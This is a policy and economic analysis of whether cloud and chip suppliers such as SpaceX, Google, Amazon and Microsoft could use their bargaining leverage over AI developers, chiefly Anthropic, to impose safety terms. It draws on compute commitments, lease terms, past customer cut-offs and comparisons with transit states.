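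Anthropic warned investors about depending on cloud suppliers that also compete with it and own shares in it. These suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its business from what it buys, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The November amendment added a warning that some suppliers rely on borrowed money and that contracted capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". None of the warnings concerns a supplier that demands safer practice. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that Anthropic considers any of these problems likely.

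### Why the reported totals differ

News reports put Anthropic's total commitments anywhere from $475 billion to $900 billion. They were counting different things at different dates.

The lowest figure covers cloud capacity only. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports at least $475 billion. Of that, $389.9 billion is for the four suppliers in the table, based on figures in the first prospectus. The rest includes deals with smaller clouds such as Nscale and Lambda. The four-supplier total adds minimums for three suppliers to a maximum for SpaceX. Without SpaceX, it would be about $354 billion.

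Kahn's higher figure, up to $750 billion, also includes deals to lease chips. It is close to the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of chip rent that Forlini reports, and $150 billion, the top of Anthropic's estimate for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Kahn may have reached it that way. Anthropic left the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations because the price and quantity are not settled.

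Forlini adds the TPU estimate to $417 billion of other deals to get $542–567 billion. The article dates those other deals to 31 December 2025, which is hard to believe because Global Data Center Hub reports only $54.6 billion in purchase commitments on that date, and Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts in 2026.

Global Data Center Hub lists Anthropic's commitments by category. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. It later added about $245 billion of obligations. These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is not a true total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated "roughly $800b".

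Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, in the amendment of 2 November. By the amendment of 10 November, the total had risen to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Even Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is more than it is certain to pay. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or premises, or falls under agreements that a party can already end. Only $69.8 billion was due within a year of 30 September. The $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft is more useful for judging its bargaining power, because that money ties it to suppliers it might want to leave.

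### Moving work to a different chip

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and a developer can copy it to another data centre without much trouble. The software that runs the model is harder to move. If the new data centre has the same kind of chip, most of the software will still work, and the main jobs are transferring data and setting up networks and security. A different kind of chip requires much more:

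1. Engineers adapt the code to a new compiler, the program that turns it into instructions for the chip. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, does not run on TPUs or Trainium.
2. They rewrite the kernels, short programs that do the heaviest calculations. Engineers tune each kernel to one chip's memory and circuits.
3. They divide the model up again. A large model runs on many chips at once, and the best way to split it depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast the chips exchange data.
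4. They test the result. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, and small differences can build up over a long training run.

A developer can move the work of answering users' questions to new chips more easily than it can move training, because it can send a few requests there first and increase the share gradually. A training run that has already started is the hardest to move. Even after a successful move, two chips with the same rated computing power can perform differently on the same job, as Epoch AI warns about its own conversions.

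Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to use several chip suppliers. It says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and it has since added AMD's. According to its prospectus, the software that assigns work among them took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic wanted the prospectus to impress investors, but its contracts do cover several kinds of chip. The software is comparable to the track laid in both Mongolian and Chinese gauges at Mongolia's new rail crossing into China.

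A developer that has written all its code for Nvidia's chips can move between clouds fairly easily, because many of them rent out Nvidia chips, but it cannot quickly leave Nvidia. A developer that relies on Trainium alone would have to change its chips to change its cloud, because Amazon designs Trainium and also runs the data centres where most of it is installed.

### Choice during a shortage

Software that runs on four kinds of chip helps a developer in a dispute with one supplier only if another has chips to spare, and few did in 2026. Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced manufacturing and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continued supply constraints for AI processors. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could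 provide.

Anthropic could still buy capacity at short notice, but at a high price. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. It spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

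In the bargaining example, a shortage worsens the developer's alternative and improves the supplier's. Suppose other suppliers raise their prices, which lowers the value of the developer's alternative from 50 to 30, and the supplier can now get 48 from another customer instead of 40. The price then rises from 45 to 59. The developer has as many suppliers to choose from as before, but threatening to switch gives it less leverage.

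A shortage can also affect every supplier at once. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX compete for Anthropic's business, but all need chips from TSMC. Mali's many routes to the sea had the same weakness. Smaller cloud companies share a financial risk too. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money for Anthropic's capacity, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its premises. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies, so Musk has an interest in saying this, but if he is even partly right, some of Anthropic's alternatives may never be built.

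However, AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Companies use much of the rest to recommend videos, select advertisements or serve other cloud customers. A developer with enough money could outbid some of these users as their contracts expire. Premise 2 is therefore stronger over weeks or months than over a year or two.

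### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic is trying to rely less on cloud providers that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that other companies run for it. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. They are not really its own, since Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

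Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the plan works. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Separate companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites. Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

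Google, one of the suppliers Anthropic wanted to depend on less, designed the chips and guarantees the rent. Mongolia's rail bypass around Ulaanbaatar is similar because it still branches off the line that Russia half owns. Neither guarantee lets Google or Broadcom take the equipment away as long as the payments arrive on time. The two companies would have more leverage before the next project, when Anthropic might need a new guarantee.

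The interest rates suggest how much such a guarantee is worth. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the $24 billion that makes up most of the debt Broadcom backs, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that it does not back. The difference would be $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the cheaper debt also has priority for repayment. But nobody knows whether lenders would have supplied the full amount without a guarantee, even at 8.5 per cent. If they would have, Anthropic would have no reason to accept a safety term that cost it more than $660 million a year to keep the guarantee. An outside audit would probably cost far less, while a long delay to a new model could easily cost more.

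The plan gives Anthropic some choice of chips, because the company secures the building first and commits to most of the chips later. It can install whichever kind is available and cheap when the building is ready. It gives up flexibility elsewhere, since some of its power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases. The plan also gives Broadcom, a chip supplier, a much more direct relationship with a developer. If a chip supplier wanted to impose a safety term, this kind of lease would be an obvious place to put it.

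### Adding a route

A landlocked state can sometimes add a transit route, as Nepal did through Visakhapatnam, but an AI developer can add a supplier faster. It can divide its work among several suppliers, shift some of it from one to another within days if the other has spare capacity, and sign up a new supplier within months. The comparison with transit therefore overstates developers' dependence in this respect.

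AI developers need new compute more often than countries need new transit routes, because chips go out of date within several years and developers' needs grow quickly. A road or railway can serve a country for decades, and a country's trade rarely triples in a year. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a developer growing at that rate kept all its existing compute but could not buy more, after one year it would have less than a third of what it needed to keep up. The supplier with the most leverage over it may therefore be the one with the next large block of chips to sell, even if the developer has never bought from that supplier.

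## Whether a supplier's threat to cut off a developer is believable

A supplier has little leverage if the developer thinks the threat is a bluff. Premise 3 (a supplier can withhold access at a cost it would bear) therefore requires a credible threat, meaning one the supplier would carry out if the developer refused its demand. The supplier would then have to either accept the cost of cutting off access or back down.

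In the bargaining example, a developer pays 55 for capacity that the supplier could rent to someone else for 40. If the capacity first stands idle, at a cost of 10, cutting off the developer reduces the supplier's income from 55 to 30. A sensible supplier would not give up 25 because the developer had refused an audit worth 2 to the supplier.

The calculation changes if other customers are watching. Suppose the supplier has twenty of them, and each would accept the audit after seeing the first developer lose its compute. The supplier then gains 40 and loses 25. A supplier with one very large customer has few others to influence this way.

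### What a cut-off costs the supplier

A supplier's largest cost in cutting off a developer is usually lost rent, because an empty data centre is nearly as expensive to own as a full one. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated in May 2026 that renting out one SpaceX data centre would bring in $3–4 billion a year, more than $2.5 billion of it cash profit. SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips, so its main remaining expense was electricity, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026).

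A supplier may also owe damages if its contract does not allow the cut-off. Cloud contracts usually cap these damages, but a developer with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue would have good reason to sue.

A supplier that cuts off one developer may lose the trust of its other customers. In May 2026 xAI gave users two weeks' notice that it was shutting down several Grok models. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that one user, who had just spent time and money moving a project to one of these models, vowed never to depend on an xAI product again. A developer that rents whole data centres has much more to fear from an unreliable supplier.

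Google and Amazon would also damage their own investments by cutting off Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a deal signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion in one signed in April. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to the company. Zinner explains that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products. SpaceX is a better test of premise 3, because its agreement with Anthropic is easier to end and its chief executive has publicly threatened to take the compute back.

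### The lease of Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed the extra capacity. Demand had forced the company to limit how much people could use Claude, and it said it would lift one of those limits for most paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

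SpaceX needed Colossus 1 less. The building dated from 2024 and was meant for training Grok, but SpaceX had moved training to the newer Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to fill the older site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's engineers had also struggled with ageing network equipment, a mixture of chip generations, and slow connections between Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away.

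Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. Three months earlier, he had called Anthropic "evil". He added that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps, but could take it back if their AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

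### Whether the contract contains Musk's condition

No published document shows that the contract contains the condition. Anthropic's announcement did not mention it, and Roytburg could not establish whether it was included. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, also found no confirmation and no stated threshold for harm.

SpaceX later gave the price, length and notice period of the agreements in its prospectus, and Anthropic did the same in October. Neither description includes a safety condition, but the full contract could still contain one, because SpaceX did not publish it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's prospectus, but no public account of them appears to mention a safety condition from SpaceX.

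SpaceX can threaten to cut off the developer because it has the right to leave the contract, and it used the same right to argue for keeping the contract private. On 29 May the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contract. A company must file a contract on which its business substantially depends. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on this one, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

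There is no public record of SpaceX invoking the condition. When Musk again discussed ending the deal, he talked about capacity and money. In late May he wrote that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, but that it would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would offer "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In June he wrote that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

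After a fixed initial period, SpaceX can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice, so it does not need a safety condition to do so. Musk's condition would matter only if it let SpaceX act during the fixed period or without waiting 90 days. It is also weak as a safety term because Anthropic cannot tell in advance what Musk would regard as harming humanity, as it could with a specific requirement such as hiring an auditor.

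### How the terms changed

The first filing, in May, put the deal at nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June it covered about 325,000 chips in both Colossus data centres. The two companies then enlarged it, and Anthropic published the new terms in October. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two versions:

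| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and the end of May 2027 |

Musk had described the original deal as a 180-day lease, which some reporters took to contradict the three-year term in SpaceX's filing. The June prospectus probably explains the difference. It set a fixed period of three months followed by 90 days' notice, so the shortest possible lease was about 180 days.

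The new terms weakened SpaceX's threat for the rest of 2026. Under the June version, it could have given notice in August and had its data centres back by November. Instead it agreed to wait until at least January, in a deal that more than doubled the monthly fee. A supplier that greatly valued the ability to stop a dangerous developer would have been reluctant to give up those months, unless it kept a separate right to act in an emergency.

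### Who depends on whom

SpaceX now relies heavily on Anthropic's rent. A customer named in its filings only as Customer B provided 19.5 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 per cent, or about $5.0 billion, in the third. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Customer B was Anthropic. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨) reports that the next-largest customer provided 16.6 per cent and may be several US government agencies counted together.

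These payments have changed SpaceX's business. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, passed revenue from its Starlink satellite internet service, and helped produce its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The AI revenue also includes revenue from Grok and from Cursor, a coding company SpaceX bought.

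Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google could have left, or taken fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX had missed a delivery date in September. At full capacity, Google and Anthropic together would pay about $48 billion a year. Musk wants SpaceX to reach $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, so two competitors in AI would supply nearly half of that revenue.

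There is some reason to doubt SpaceX's claim that it could easily find other customers. Admitting that it depended on Anthropic would have required it to file the contract, so it had a reason to play down that dependence. It also made the claim when the fee was $1.25 billion a month. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would need to replace about $37 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. SpaceX could divide the capacity among several customers, but that would take longer to arrange.

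SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion in rent for each month the capacity sat idle. If it then found customers willing to pay 10 per cent more, it would need ten months to recover each month's lost rent. If it had to accept 20 per cent less, it would lose another $7.4 billion a year. Using the capacity for Grok instead looks unattractive. In May Chkaiban put Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year. In November Musk told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence because Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent them, according to *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026).

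Anthropic also depends on SpaceX. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and if it is Customer B, about half of that went to SpaceX. A sudden cut-off would quickly hurt Anthropic's sales because about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of its revenue also comes from contracts that let customers leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports.

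Bargaining power is likely to shift towards Anthropic if its other suppliers deliver on time. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can give notice in January 2027, months before much of the capacity meant to replace short-term compute arrives. They also expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, since its contract is expensive and easy to leave. A threat from SpaceX to end the deal would therefore worry Anthropic most in early 2027. By 2028, Anthropic might be able to make the same threat to SpaceX.

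Even in early 2027, a threat over price would be easier to believe than one over an audit, because SpaceX would receive billions of dollars for the risk it had taken if Anthropic gave in. It would gain little from an audit unless it cared about the audit for its own sake.

Musk may not calculate this way. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, and that the remaining risk came from Musk's habit of changing his mind rather than from the contract's wording. Unpredictability makes a threat more believable but less useful. If Anthropic thought Musk might take the compute back even if it met his terms, it would have little reason to meet them.

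### Transit states that earn money from their neighbours

Transit states have the same problem when they depend on a landlocked neighbour's business. Djibouti's ports handle mostly Ethiopian cargo. Closing them would severely harm Ethiopia, but Djibouti would also lose one of its main sources of income, so a threat to close them over a minor dispute would be hard to believe.

The loss can last, as it did for Eritrea's port of Assab. When war drove Ethiopia's trade to Djibouti in 1998, Assab lost nearly all its business, and Ethiopia did not bring it back after the fighting ended. Because they were at war, both governments were willing to bear losses that would have made no sense in a dispute over port fees.

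India had much less to lose from restricting Nepal's trade, because Nepal was a small customer and India's very large economy did not rely on transit fees. India's threats were therefore credible, as the 1989 closures showed, although they did not secure everything it wanted.

SpaceX's position is closer to Djibouti's than to India's. However, Djibouti cannot replace Ethiopia as a customer, because only a few countries are near enough to use its ports, whereas SpaceX can rent its chips to customers anywhere in the world if there is enough demand. SpaceX's threat to cut off Anthropic is therefore more credible during a chip shortage, when Anthropic would also find it hardest to replace the lost capacity.

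### Three times a cloud supplier cut off a customer

Cloud suppliers sometimes cut off customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021, and Microsoft withdrew services from an Indian oil company and an Israeli military unit in 2025.

| Customer | Trigger | Speed | Customer's size | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parler | posts encouraging violence | little more than a day's notice | about 12 million users | offline for five weeks, then returned with another host |
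| Nayara Energy | EU sanctions | four days after the sanctions | a refinery producing about 20 million tonnes a year | Microsoft restored service after about eight days |
| Israeli military unit | reports of mass surveillance | seven weeks after the reports | thousands of terabytes of stored data | lost some services, reportedly after moving its data |

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the site the next night. It had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract required 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that it could suspend a customer at once for breaking its rules, and on 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned in February with a smaller host.

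At about the same time, Apple carried out its own threat and removed Parler from its app store. Apple had more influence than Amazon over what happened next, because Parler could find another host but only Apple could let it back into the iPhone's app store. The app returned in May, after Apple accepted changes to how Parler moderated posts.

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy on 22 July 2025. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49 per cent of it. Nayara's staff lost access to email and Teams. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. Microsoft was trying to comply with sanctions rather than to change how Nayara ran its refinery, so the case proves little about bargaining. It does show how quickly a large company can lose essential software, and that a lawsuit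 can help to get it back.

The Israeli case is the closest to a safety term, because Microsoft enforced a rule about how customers use its technology. In August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

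All three customers were small compared with their suppliers. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $45 billion in 2020, and Microsoft's total revenue was more than $280 billion in the year to June 2025, so losing these customers would have barely affected either company's revenue. By contrast, Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue.

Public pressure also made it hard for Amazon and Microsoft to do nothing. Amazon employees had demanded action over Parler and Microsoft employees over Israel, and Microsoft risked breaking European law if it ignored the sanctions. A frontier developer's suppliers could face similar pressure if one of its models helped someone carry out a deadly attack. They might face lawsuits and angry customers, and cutting the developer off could do them less harm than keeping it as a customer. That makes a threat over gross misconduct believable, but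 a missed audit would not cause the same outcry.

A frontier developer's size makes it harder to cut off as quickly as Amazon cut off Parler. Amazon could do that in a day because hardly anyone else relied on Parler. Hospitals, banks and governments use Claude, so a supplier that shut down much of Anthropic's capacity overnight would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. But Anthropic's size would also make a cut-off more damaging to it. Parler needed only five weeks to find another host, while no supplier keeps several hundred thousand spare chips ready for Anthropic.

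### Threats that work without being used

A supplier might never need to carry out its threat. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side whose threat succeeds avoids the losses of carrying it out, because the other side gives in first. Some developers may have quietly accepted their suppliers' terms before any cutoff, as Bhutan may have done with India's.

A threat can work even if the developer doubts it. In the bargaining example, the developer keeps 45 from the deal, and an audit would cost it 8. If a sudden cut-off would leave it with nothing, it should accept the audit if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 8 in 45, or about 18 per cent. But if 90 days' notice gave it time to find an alternative worth 30, it would lose only 15, and the chance would have to be above 53 per cent. Notice periods like the one in SpaceX's contract therefore make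 a doubtful threat much weaker.

There is little reason to think Musk's condition influenced Anthropic in this way, though it could have done so without anyone outside noticing. No report connects any change in Anthropic's safety practice with SpaceX, and the condition is too vague for Anthropic to easily know what to change. Anthropic also had its own reasons to avoid harming people, including its reputation and the law, so its good behaviour would not be evidence that the threat had worked.

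A supplier can also lose business by making a threat it never carries out. A developer that takes the threat seriously may comply, but it may also start looking for other suppliers. Anthropic needed capacity and wanted cheaper compute, so it would probably have turned to smaller clouds and leased its own chips even without Musk's remark, but the remark gave it another reason to do so.

A supplier's threat to refuse a new contract is more believable than a threat to end an existing one, because the supplier has no income from the new contract yet to lose. Musk met Anthropic's staff before the lease, and he says he was comfortable with it only after they had satisfied him. But he may have been less willing to refuse than this suggests, because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and analysts told Roytburg that it needed a prominent customer to convince investors that it had a serious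 cloud business.

Suppliers can also make smaller threats. They can delay the next block of chips or, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, withdraw some services and leave the rest running. Two of Anthropic's suppliers could make a threat that would cost them even less, because they have promised Anthropic money they have not yet paid. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets, and Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Zinner. If a future agreement made one of those payments depend on a safety audit, the supplier could withhold the money without leaving any data centre idle.

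## Whether suppliers want safety terms and can check them

A supplier can punish a developer for skipping a safety audit only if it wanted the audit enough to require it in the contract and can find out that the developer skipped it. Premise 4 (suppliers want safer practice) and premise 5 (suppliers can write safety terms and check that developers keep them) cover these two requirements. When the price is negotiable, the supplier must value the term more than it costs the developer, so a mild preference is not enough to satisfy premise 4.

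### What suppliers gain from safer customers

Legal liability is the most direct reason for a supplier to want safety terms. If a model trained in its data centre helped someone attack a power grid, the victims might sue the supplier as well as the developer. But liability could discourage a supplier from checking a developer's safety. A supplier that had read the developer's test results could hardly claim it knew nothing, so its lawyers might advise it not to ask for them.

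Suppliers act to protect their reputations mostly after something has gone wrong. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit after newspapers reported the unit's surveillance and employees protested. Such pressure makes a supplier react to a scandal but gives it less reason to pay for tests that might prevent one.

Suppliers that own shares in a developer would lose money if a disaster ruined it, but they also profit from fast releases. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June 2026, worth roughly $135 billion. Suppose releasing a model three months early would raise Anthropic's value by 2 per cent but carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would halve it. Google would gain about $2.7 billion against an expected loss of about $0.7 billion, so it would favour the early release.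 Any other shareholder would too, since harm to outsiders affects shareholders only if it lowers the value of their shares.

A supplier has more reason than a single developer to fear regulation. One developer's disaster could bring strict rules for the whole industry, and a supplier that sells to many developers would lose business from all of them. Nvidia is probably the most exposed to this risk, though it often has no contract with the developers that use its chips.

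Regulation has already affected how Microsoft treats its own models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how it tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026 to match new rules in the European Union, California and New York. The company says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

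### Reasons to leave safety out of the contract

Suppliers make money when developers use more compute. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. OpenAI also plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). If a strict safety term led OpenAI to move a tenth of its business elsewhere, Microsoft would lose about $1 billion in revenue a quarter.

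OpenAI can turn to another supplier. It has a deal with Amazon worth up to $50 billion, according to index.vn. A supplier that asks for stricter safety terms than its competitors may therefore lose the customer without making anyone safer.

Many suppliers also train their own models. In June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) noted that Microsoft's rewritten agreement with OpenAI left it free to compete with OpenAI directly. Microsoft released a public preview of its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 in August, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A supplier that competes with a developer may want to delay that developer's next release for reasons that have little to do with safety. It may also be reluctant to set a standard that its own models would have to meet.

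Microsoft's enterprise contracts for AI services require human oversight and access controls and forbid using the services to harm people, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). For a few services, such as facial recognition, customers must also register their intended use and get approval first.

Microsoft's framework sets no conditions for developers that rent chips on Azure to train their own models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft substantially retrains it, using more than a third as much compute as the original training. Microsoft could write the framework's detailed safety standard into its contracts with Azure developers, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

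### What suppliers have asked for

The terms suppliers have already negotiated are the best evidence of what they want. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

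| What suppliers obtained | Terms described by the FTC staff | Terms by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares or a claim on profits | Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI; Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic | Google held about 14% of Anthropic |
| Spending commitments | Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google | at least $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google |
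| Exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud |
| Information and technology | suppliers received financial data, model specifications and development methods | Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |

None of the key terms in the FTC staff's summary is a safety condition. The staff removed confidential details before publication, so the contracts may contain smaller safety terms that are not public. But a supplier that cared strongly about safety would probably have negotiated for safety terms alongside shares and exclusivity, and the staff would have had reason to mention them.

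Developers received benefits in return, including discounts that were sometimes much larger than the suppliers advertised. One supplier noted in an internal document that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

At least one supplier obtained control over when a developer could release its models. The developer had to keep the models on the supplier's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own first. This term protected the supplier's sales, but it shows that a developer will let a supplier restrict its releases. The supplier could also check compliance easily, because it could see which models the developer was selling.

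Suppliers also obtained a lot of information. One tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need in the coming years. Some received technical details about new models and how they were tested. A supplier with rights like these could also ask for safety test results. But the FTC staff warn that suppliers could use such information to build competing products, which gives developers a good reason to refuse.

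### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to a safety term with their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in a 2023 policy statement that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them to. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in other products. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

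The arrangement did not always work, and once the supplier was at fault. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. The incident was among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

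Another witness, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Both women had left the company and gave evidence in Elon Musk's bitterly contested lawsuit against it. If they were right, one partner could ignore the review and an executive of the other could misstate whether it applied. A supplier that relied on the developer to say when a review was due could be misled in the same way.

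Unlike a company that only rents out chips, Microsoft was also putting OpenAI's models into its own products, so a dangerous or embarrassing answer would reach people under Microsoft's name. Suppliers probably have a stronger interest in testing models they sell themselves, as Amazon sells Claude. But selling the model also gave Microsoft a reason to hurry, as the India launch shows.

It is unclear what became of the board. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention it.

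### The clause on artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also contained a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

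Unlike the safety terms considered so far, this clause let the developer limit its supplier. It was meant to keep a very powerful technology out of purely commercial control, but it did not require OpenAI to test or secure anything. It was also hard to apply, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and both companies had billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by denying that it had arrived.

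The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026, as The Decoder reported. According to Microsoft, the new terms are:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
- OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. They will still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes.
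- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

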